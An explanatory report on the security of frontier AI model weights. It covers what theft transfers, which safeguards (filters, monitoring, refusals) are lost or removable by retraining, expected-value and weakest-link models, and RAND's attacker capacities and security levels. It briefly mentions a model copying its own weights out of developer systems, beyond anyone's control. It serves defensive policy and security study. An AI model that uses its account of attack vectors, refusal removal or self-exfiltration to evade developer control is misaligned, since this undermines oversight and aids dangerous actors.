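# How weak security of AI model weights passes AI capability to less careful actors

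## What is transferred when model weights are stolen?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns during training, which encode its capabilities. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, keeps the weights as a file on its own or rented servers. Anyone who copies that file and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial loss, because the developer's rules about who may use the model, and for what, constrain only people who access it through the developer.

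### Weights, training and inference

Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple, connected processing units. A weight is the strength of one of these connections, as the *International AI Safety Report* explains (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). During training, the developer shows the network an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The model's knowledge of chemistry or programming ends up spread across the weights, rather than being written by engineers as a set of rules.

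Training has two main stages. Pre-training feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the base model with chosen examples and feedback on its answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

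Producing the weights of a leading model is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of estimates up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. These figures cover only the final run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that total includes the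 cost of serving customers as well as training.

Inference means running the trained model. The network uses its weights to compute an answer to a user's text, without changing the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. At that price, the $78 million for GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens.

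Inference takes more computing now than it did then, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, it cited the danger of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that Richard Whaling of the cybersecurity startup Charlemagne Labs thought the company probably also lacked the chips to serve the model at scale. Running a model is easier for a thief, who may want only a few copies, than for the developer, which must serve many customers at once.

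Model weights take little storage or time to copy. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. RAND notes, however, that the size of the weights makes copying easier to monitor or prevent.

Besides the weights file, a thief needs to know the model's architecture, the plan of how the network's parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is much less information and more of the staff have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. Running the model also takes some expertise. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights, in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024),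 *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Commercial products also include software besides the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface and web access, and developers increasingly add "scaffolding", which helps a model to plan and to act on a computer. A thief would have to build or find a replacement for this software, so a stolen model may at first do less than the same model does in its developer's product.

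The weights also leave out much of what the developer knows about building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as a separate target with its own defences. A company can keep weights in one guarded place because they are a single digital object, whereas algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model, are spread across code, documents, conversations and what employees remember. Someone who has the weights can still work out some of the innovations that went into them. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it produces an imitation of the model rather than the model itself.

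### Which safeguards stay behind

Many of the safeguards that limit what people can do with a model are separate programs and procedures that the developer runs around the model on its own servers. The developer can require an account and verify the user's identity. Filters screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Monitors check for suspicious patterns of use, or for signs of a harmful plan in the model's chain of reasoning, and the developer can cut off customers who misuse the service. None of these safeguards are in the weights, so they are absent from the start when a thief runs the model on other computers.

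The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model. According to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models on June 12, 2026, and both went offline. Such an order works because the models run only on machines the developer controls, so it would not have stopped someone with a stolen copy from running it.

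Other safeguards are copied with the file, because developers build them into the weights during training. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. They reward the model for refusing harmful requests and train it to resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Some also try to suppress particular abilities after training, a technique called unlearning.

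Some of these trained-in safeguards survive theft better than others. Nevo pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the model's refusals by training it further. Filtering the training data holds up better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, although it can also remove some useful abilities. A thief might also copy the base model before post-training has taught it to refuse.

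Safeguards outside the weights matter most for the models that worry developers most. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were judging each model together with its safeguards, so their judgement does not apply to the weights alone.

### Theft compared with open release

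Most frontier models are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

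| | Access through the developer's service | Open release | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | Customers, on the developer's terms | Anyone with the hardware | The thief, and anyone the thief shares it with |
| Who knows about it | The public | The public | Possibly only the thief |
| Account checks, filters, monitoring | In force | Only where a new host adds them | Only if the thief wants them |
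| Trained-in refusals | In force, though jailbreaks sometimes work | Removable | Removable |
| Later fixes | The developer applies them for everyone | Each holder decides | They never reach the stolen copy |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Study by outside researchers | Limited | Wide | None |

Theft and open release are alike mainly in that neither can be undone. After an open release, a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which deters many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. If only a single thief has the weights, the developer cannot get that copy back but still has reason to guard the original against other attackers.

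Theft has one advantage over open release, which is that it puts the model in fewer hands at first. Open release makes the model available to every ill-intentioned person, but also to researchers, small companies and speakers of minority languages who adapt it to their needs. A stolen model initially goes only to someone who was prepared to break in for it. The thief can then sell the file or publish it, and publication amounts to an open release that the developer never chose.

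Secrecy makes a theft more harmful. When a developer publishes weights, outside researchers can examine them, look for flaws and test what the model can do. After an undetected theft, no outside researchers are doing this work, but the thief can study the model for as long as they like. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A stolen copy would serve them better because it is the same model the developer is still selling. A theft could therefore weaken the safeguards on the developer's own service.

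A developer that plans to publish weights can also prepare the model for release. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them for harmful tasks and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A developer that expects its model to stay behind filters has less reason to run that test, or to filter the training data, which also removes useful abilities. If the weights then leak, whoever obtains them gets a model that was not prepared for release.

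Theft can also transfer closed models, which are on average more capable than open ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A thief could take a model that even paying customers cannot use. In April 2026, for example, Fortune described Anthropic's Mythos as unavailable to consumers and businesses while the company worked on safeguards for it.

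Whether theft is worse than open release depends on the model. If a model is harmless in anyone's hands, open release spreads its benefits, while theft mostly hurts the owner. If a small group could use the model to cause a catastrophe, the narrower reach of theft does little to reduce the danger, because a single bad recipient may be enough.

### The argument and its premises

The argument below concerns theft by people and organisations, including criminals, rival companies, states, and insiders (employees, contractors or suppliers with legitimate access to a developer's systems). A model that copies its own weights out of those systems is a different case, because it may then be under no one's control.

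1. A model's weights carry its capability, so anyone who holds them and can pay for inference can use it.
2. Some actors other than the developer are able to take the weights.
3. Those actors gain something from the theft that they lacked before.
4. Those actors are less careful than the developer, in that they would take fewer precautions against misuse, accidents or loss of control.
5. Therefore the value to the world of training a model depends on how well the developer secures its weights.

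The sections below test each of these premises. The first is the most certain, though a thief still needs chips, expertise and surrounding software. The second depends on the attacker and the defender. RAND grades attackers from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and a company that can stop amateurs may be unable to stop those operations. The third fails if an equally good model is already free to download, or if the thief was about to train one anyway. In either case, the developer loses money but the theft has little effect on the rest of the world.

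Bengio and colleagues support the fourth premise by observing that malicious actors with stolen weights would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage frontier companies to deploy their models safely. This is convincing for a criminal gang, but less obviously true of a rival company or a government laboratory, which may have a reputation to protect and its own reasons to fear an accident.

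A chance of theft lowers the value of training a model, though not necessarily below zero. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the theft is and how much harm would follow. Some developers already act as though the reduction is large enough to change their plans. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic stated in its 2026 share prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new base model for over a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft.

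## How does the chance of theft change the value of training a model?

A short formula can show how far the chance of theft lowers the value of training a model. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, useful mainly for seeing which facts matter most. It has four terms:

- V is the benefit to the world if only the developer holds the model's capability.
- L is the loss to the world if a less careful actor gets the capability too.
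- p is the chance that such an actor steals the weights while they still matter, meaning before equally capable models are widespread.
- q is the chance that the actor would have had the capability by then anyway, by training a model or downloading one.

A theft makes a difference only if it happens and the thief would otherwise have gone without the capability. The expected loss is therefore p(1 − q)L, and training the model is worth:

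V − p(1 − q)L

Training breaks even, in its effect on the world, when:

p = V / ((1 − q)L)

### One developer

Suppose that V is 10, L is 100 and q is 0, so the thief has no other way to get the capability. Training breaks even at a 10% chance of theft. It is worth 9 at a 1% chance and −10 at a 20% chance. If q is 0.5, half of the expected loss would have happened without the theft, so the break-even chance doubles to 20%. The table gives the break-even chance for other values of L and q, with V still at 10.

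| | L = 20 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| q = 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| q = 0.9 | Training is worthwhile even if theft is certain | 100% | 10% |

The loss L has to include any part of V that the theft destroys, as well as new harm. Some of the benefit of training a model may come from being ahead of others. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, key adversaries who stole weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen racing between developers.

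The formula also gives the value of better security. With L at 100 and q at 0, each percentage point cut from the chance of theft, p, adds 1 to the value of training. Cutting p from 10% to 1% is worth 9, nearly as much as the model itself.

The chance of theft, p, grows for as long as the weights are worth stealing. A 5% annual chance becomes just under 10% over two years and about 19% over four. A developer with a long lead, measured by the time a rival would need to catch up through its own work, therefore has more to protect and must protect it for longer.

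If several kinds of thief are possible, each needs its own p, q and L. For example, a state might have an 8% chance of stealing the weights, a 75% chance of building an equal model anyway, and an L of 50, which adds 1 to the expected loss. A criminal group might have only a 2% chance of stealing them, no other route to the capability, and an L of 400, which adds 8. The criminal group adds more to the expected loss, despite being less likely to succeed, because it could never have trained the model itself and would do more damage with it.

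Suppose a developer considers only its own interests, keeps 4 of the 10 units of benefit as profit, and would bear only 5 of the 100 units of loss. It expects to gain from training the model until the chance of theft passes 80%, although the world is worse off on average above 10%. Cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 1% is worth 9 units to the world but only 0.45 to the developer. So a company that spends what is sensible for its shareholders will spend much less on security than everyone else would want.

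### Several developers with equal models

A thief who wants a particular level of capability can take it from any developer that has reached it. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and developer i has a chance p_i of losing its weights. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If each of four developers has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If three of them cut their chance to 1%, the total falls to about 13%, most of which comes from the fourth developer. If the fourth does the same, the total falls to 4%.

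Each developer's improvement does more good when the others are already secure. If one developer goes from 10% to 1% while the rest stay at 10%, the total falls by 6.6 percentage points. If it does so after the others have made the same improvement, the total falls by 8.7 points. This is a mild version of the collective-action problem that Google DeepMind (2025) described when it updated its safety framework, in which one developer's measures to secure frontier models have much less social value if the rest of the field does not apply them.

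The problem is more severe if the attacker chooses its target. Suppose the attacker compares the four developers and makes a single attempt on the easiest. With one developer at 10%, the chance of theft stays at 10% whatever the other three do. Their spending does nothing to keep the capability from the thief until the fourth developer improves as well. (The total is lower than 34% because the attacker tries once, rather than four times.)

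Real attackers probably fall between these two cases. An attacker that fails against one company can move on to the next, which brings the total closer to the independent case. A flaw in software that all four companies use could expose them together, and the thefts would then tend to coincide, which would bring the total below 34%. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that adopting certain mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. That is right for an attacker who always finds the easiest target, but in the independent case a single developer's improvement still removes most of the risk that its own model adds.

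Under the same framework, Google can judge its security adequate in several ways. One is that its protection matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models of similar capability. If all four developers in the example used that test, each could cite the other three's security to justify its own, and all four could stay at 10%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) permits a related argument, called marginal risk analysis, that the company's own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic adopted its current approach because it feared that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". When the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight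 body. Anthropic must also compare its capabilities and protections with those of its competitors.

Marginal reasoning is correct for one developer, but it undercounts the total risk when every developer uses it. If three developers each have a 10% chance of theft, a thief has a 27% chance of getting an equal model, so a fourth developer with the same 10% chance adds only 7.3 percentage points. If all four count only what they add, their figures sum to 29 points. The actual risk is 34%, so about 5 points go uncounted.

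### Weakest-link goods

Economists call a benefit a public good if everyone shares it whether or not they helped pay for it. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. The amount of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. The amount of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough for everyone.

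Keeping a capability away from careless actors is a weakest-link good if attackers pick the easiest target. Each developer contributes the security of its own weights, and the least secure developer determines how well everyone is protected. If attacks are independent, the good is only partly weakest-link, because every developer's security adds some protection.

Hirshleifer found that free riding, in which people leave the effort to others, tends to cause a smaller shortfall in weakest-link goods than in goods where contributions simply add up, because nobody can rely on a neighbour's effort to make up for their own neglect. The shortfall is worst for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this theory in experiments where people contributed in sequence.

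Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. In his model, each participant i gains a value v_i if the system works and pays c_i for each unit of effort. The probability that the system works is P, which rises with effort but by less and less. If the system is only as reliable as its least careful participant, the payoff to participant i is:

P(min(x₁, x₂))v_i − c_i x_i

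Here x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of the two participants. Doing more than the other wastes money, so each matches the other's effort until more effort is not worth the cost. This gives a range of Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither can gain by changing their own effort alone. They run from no effort by either participant to both making as much effort as the one with the lower ratio of benefit to cost is willing to make. Varian considers this highest level the natural outcome, since both prefer it to the others.

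Adding participants who differ in how burdensome they find effort makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome. This suggests that each new company to reach the frontier lowers the protection of the whole field, unless it is at least as secure as the least secure company already there.

Varian also found that identical participants do not underinvest if they settle on the highest equilibrium. This result does not carry over to AI developers, because Varian's participants bear the whole loss between them and AI developers do not. Suppose a theft from any of the four developers causes a loss of 5 to each of them and 80 to everyone else, or 100 in all, and that the four have equal security and always raise it together. Each developer will spend another unit only if the joint increase cuts the chance of theft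 by at least 20 percentage points, since 20% of 5 is 1. The increase costs 4 in total, so it is worth it for the world if it cuts the chance by at least 4 points, since 4% of 100 is 4. The developers therefore stop spending much too early, even though they cooperate perfectly.

Liability could make developers count more of the loss. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, but Varian showed that this does not generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule can, because it sets a standard of care and makes only those who fall below it pay. If one participant meets the standard, the other's best choice is to meet it too. The standard also helps participants settle on a good equilibrium rather than a bad one.

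*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyzes a "weakest-target game", in which an attacker takes only the least protected target and leaves the others unharmed. Each participant tries to be slightly more secure than the least secure one, and in almost all settings they spend more than would be best for the group. The cheapest solution for the group is to leave one participant undefended as a sacrifice, or to set up a decoy.

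The theft of weights combines features of both games. The attacker may choose the weakest target, but can then use the stolen capability against anyone. Sacrificing one of four equally capable models would therefore protect nobody. Some of the harm, such as lost sales and embarrassment, falls only on the company that loses its weights. This gives each developer a reason to be more secure than its least secure rival, but not to be secure enough to stop a capable attacker.

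A developer's security can also help other developers by discouraging attacks on all of them. In *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams modelled attackers who keep attacking until the expected reward no longer covers the cost. In their model, attackers cannot tell which targets are vulnerable, so better defences at one company make the whole group less attractive. The company gets only part of this benefit and still spends too little on security. They conclude that a policy-maker could improve the outcome by setting minimum levels of spending.

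One developer's security may deter attackers or divert them to its rivals, depending on how much attackers can learn about each developer's defenses. There are only a few frontier developers, so a determined attacker can probably learn which is easiest to steal from, and diversion seems more likely. The argument for a common minimum standard holds either way.

### The unilateralist's curse

Theft also increases the number of people who can make decisions about a model. Even well-meaning people sometimes misjudge whether an action is safe, so the more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will do something unsafe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

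In their model, N people each consider an action that any one of them could take. All want what is best for everyone, but none knows the action's true value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, let e be the chance that one person mistakenly thinks it good. The chance that at least one person acts is then:

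1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly acting. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

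Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The four governments' caution could not keep the mechanism secret once a fifth party knew it and thought it should be public.

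Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be a similar decision, with much the same effect whoever made it. At first, only companies able to train such a model can publish one. Theft removes that limit. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval-based regulation of frontier AI, points out that holding the weights is functionally equivalent to having trained the model. If the thief shares the file, N rises with every new holder. A developer's security determines how many people can publish such a model without being able to train one.

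The formula above uses the same chance of a mistake for everyone, but a thief may be more reckless than the developers, or may not care about the common good at all. Suppose four developers each have a 16% chance of publishing and a thief has a 50% chance. Adding the thief raises the chance that at least one of them publishes from about 50% to 75%, as much as adding four more developers with a 16% chance each. For actions such as running experiments with the model, the harm may also depend on who takes them, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume it does not.

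Theft also undermines their remedy. They propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone, for example by requiring stronger evidence that the action is good. In one version of their model, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, the estimate a person should require before acting rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. To make this adjustment, people typically have to know or estimate how many others could act, and a secret theft increases that number without their knowledge. A thief also has little reason to follow the rule.

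Having more decision-makers can help when an action is beneficial, because one person's excessive caution will not prevent it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This objection has some merit for publishing research or exposing wrongdoing, where acting alone has sometimes served the public well, but it is weaker for the theft of weights, because the argument there concerns models that would be dangerous in careless hands.

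Fear of careless rivals can make developers less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. If a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, and each is equally likely to cause it, its size doesn't affect the decision to race. But if a developer believes it is safer than its rival, a worse disaster gives it more reason to finish first. The developers most worried about catastrophe may then race hardest. A high estimate of L could therefore lead a developer to train sooner, even though in the simple formula a high L is a reason for restraint.

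### Where the model is fragile

Nobody has measured p, q or L. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This does not show that p is low, because a successful spy would try to leave no trace, and past attempts targeted models less worth stealing. Estimates of q depend on how quickly other developers catch up and what they release openly, both of which can change within months.

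L is the most uncertain of the three, and its higher possible values dominate the result. If L is equally likely to be 20 or 1,000, its average is 510, and with V at 10 and q at 0 the break-even chance of theft is about 2%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely and someone who thinks it fairly likely can therefore accept the same formula and reach opposite conclusions about whether to train.

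Dangerous models are likely to attract better attackers, so p and L tend to rise together. Suppose a developer trains two models, each with a benefit of 10 and a q of 0. One has a 5% chance of theft and an L of 20, and the other has a 15% chance and an L of 180. Their expected losses are 1 and 27, an average of 14, so the pair does more harm than good. Almost all of the harm comes from the second model, and the developer would do better to train only the first. Multiplying the average chance of 10% by the average L of 100 would give an expected loss of only 10 per model, which wrongly suggests that the models break even.

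The cost of running a stolen model could reduce L. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing used for training stays at about the level of GPT-4, while the computing used for inference grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference, and running the model at the scale of a leading commercial service would cost much more than training it had. This would limit a thief who wanted to run a rival service or a large automated research programme, but it would matter much less to one who needed a few good answers about how to build a weapon.

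Finally, the formula assumes that L is positive, which is true only if the thief would do more harm than good with the model. A thief as careful as the developer might cause little loss, and one that used the model mainly to defend itself might even make the world safer. Anthropic's policy makes a related distinction when it recommends that developers across the industry protect their most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies and states inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

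## Which attackers does each security level stop?

The chance of theft depends on who is trying to take the weights and how well the developer protects them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report cited above, sets out the usual scale for both. It sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The numbers match, so a developer at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to OC3. The scale was still in use in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions and added a parallel set of levels for protecting algorithmic insights.

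### How RAND made the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. They used these interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that were not public.

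| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known flaws in software that nobody has updated |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A weakness in the encryption behind a login |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software |
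| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | An intruder in a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | A compromised supplier of software or equipment |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion of staff |

The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each vector. The scores run from 1, for a chance of up to 20%, to 5, for a chance above 80%. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Success meant getting closer to the weights, though other defences might remain. RAND used the scores to introduce each protective measure at the lowest security level whose matching attackers have more than a minimal chance of succeeding with the vector it blocks.

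### Five kinds of attacker

Each operational capacity describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Capacity | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Vectors with at least a 40% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | 3 of 38 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | 5 |
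| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million | 19 |
| OC4 | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100 | A year | $10 million | 29 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 36 |

The last column counts the vectors that the experts scored 3 or higher. The count rises most at OC3, where attackers can bribe staff, compromise suppliers and find new software flaws. OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill than a crime syndicate but start with access to the company's systems. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

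The same state can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations get OC5 resources. The budgets also understate a state's advantage, because a state can reuse tools and access it paid for long ago.

Part of that advantage comes from zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The experts gave OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of finding and using an individual zero-day, but only a 20–40% chance of having a large supply. They put OC5 attackers' chance of having a large supply above 80%. Some states can require people to hand over such flaws. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence there to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

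### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

SL1 should stop amateurs. The developer uses reputable cloud providers and commercial security products, encrypts the weights, and asks staff for proof of identity beyond a password. RAND advises companies at this level not to build their own security software, because they are more likely to create new flaws than to fix old ones.

SL2 should stop professional hackers who are not making a determined effort against the developer in particular. It consists mostly of industry best practice, applied to every system because one neglected system can compromise the others. The developer keeps the weights only on servers. Researchers may make copies within the company's network, but the developer must either block copies that break the security rules or regularly search for them. Staff log in with physical security keys. The developer installs security updates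 on personal devices within about seven days and on production systems within 21. Outside specialists test its defences.

Some habits of AI research conflict with even these measures. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer. Storing weights this way is enough for a company to fail SL2.

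RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. But neither level covers insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

### SL3: organised crime and insiders

At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker may already work for the company, know a zero-day flaw, or have studied the system for longer than its builders did. It therefore reduces how many people and programs can access the weights. Even authorised staff cannot open the file directly. Customers send text and get text back, while researchers use reviewed programs that let them run or adjust the model without copying it. Researchers who need more freedom can work in a room that has no outside connections and that no storage device may enter or leave.

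Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of why the number of people with access matters. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% confident that each is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. RAND suggests no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. With the same confidence in each person, that cuts the chance of a leak to 33%.

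Two-person approval lowers it further. Under this rule, a sensitive action, such as changing the code that guards the weights, goes ahead only if at least two people agree to it. If each of n employees has an independent chance d of being dishonest, the chance that the group contains at least two dishonest people is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ − nd(1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹

With d at 2%, the chance that the group contains enough dishonest people for a theft is:

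| | 50 people have access | 20 people have access |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 64% | 33% |
| Two people must agree | 26% | 6% |

The second row probably overstates the risk from colluding staff, because two dishonest employees would still have to find and trust each other. It also leaves out the risk that an attacker takes over two honest employees' computers and supplies both approvals. SL4 addresses this by requiring a wait of at least 24 hours before approved changes take effect, to give other staff time to notice and object.

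SL3 also requires background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The developer must train staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that colleagues had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Suppliers whose staff or software could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. The security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the developer's staff, whichever is larger.

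### SL4 and SL5: states

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. At the most critical points, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware and relies on specialised hardware for protection instead.

One of the main measures is network isolation. The developer keeps the weights on machines that are physically separate from the rest of its systems, with a few defined connections to the outside. Simple, single-purpose hardware at each connection can pass only requests to run the model or, where necessary, train it. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions.

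Another measure is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. That part runs only approved code and releases the model's answer but never the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this measure is important, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for production use and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

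SL4 requires changes to how the company works as well as to its equipment. RAND calls for a security team of about 100, including at least ten people with direct experience of state attackers. The team can veto product decisions that would weaken security, even when a veto would lose the company money.

SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. For training and much research, the developer uses a network with no connection to the outside world. Armed guards protect it, and nobody may work on it alone. Isolation alone is not enough. RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers a 60–80% chance of reaching a network isolated this way.

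A model that serves the public cannot be completely isolated, because customers have to reach it. For such models, RAND proposes a new device based on the hardware security module, a sealed machine that uses a secret key without revealing it. The AI version would hold the whole model and answer requests, but would have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Designers would have to work out, for example, how to let a developer copy the model onto more machines when demand rises without giving a thief the same ability.

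The higher levels also require more layers of defence. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. If an attacker has a chance b of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all k layers is bᵏ:

| Chance of passing each layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
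| 30% | 9% | 0.8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |

An attacker who usually fails at each layer of security will struggle to get through two, but one who usually succeeds has a substantial chance of getting through even eight. This assumes the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off four layers, those four provide little more protection than one.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. It estimated that developing and installing the critical measures might take about five years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to set out detailed requirements for SL5.

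### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the text a model normally sends to its users. A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold them. The time needed to copy a file is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 / speed in bits per second

Copying the two-terabyte model from the first section takes about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second (16 trillion bits divided by 10 million bits per second is 1.6 million seconds), compared with four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. The slower transfer gives the developer more chances to notice unusual traffic and cut the connection.

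RAND's limits are much stricter than this. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights may together take out less than about 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, the limit is about 5% per year, but it covers every continuous connection, and hardware enforces it. For the two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes per year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years. SL5 allows no more than 50 gigabytes per month to leave a completely isolated network, so the same copy would take more than three years.

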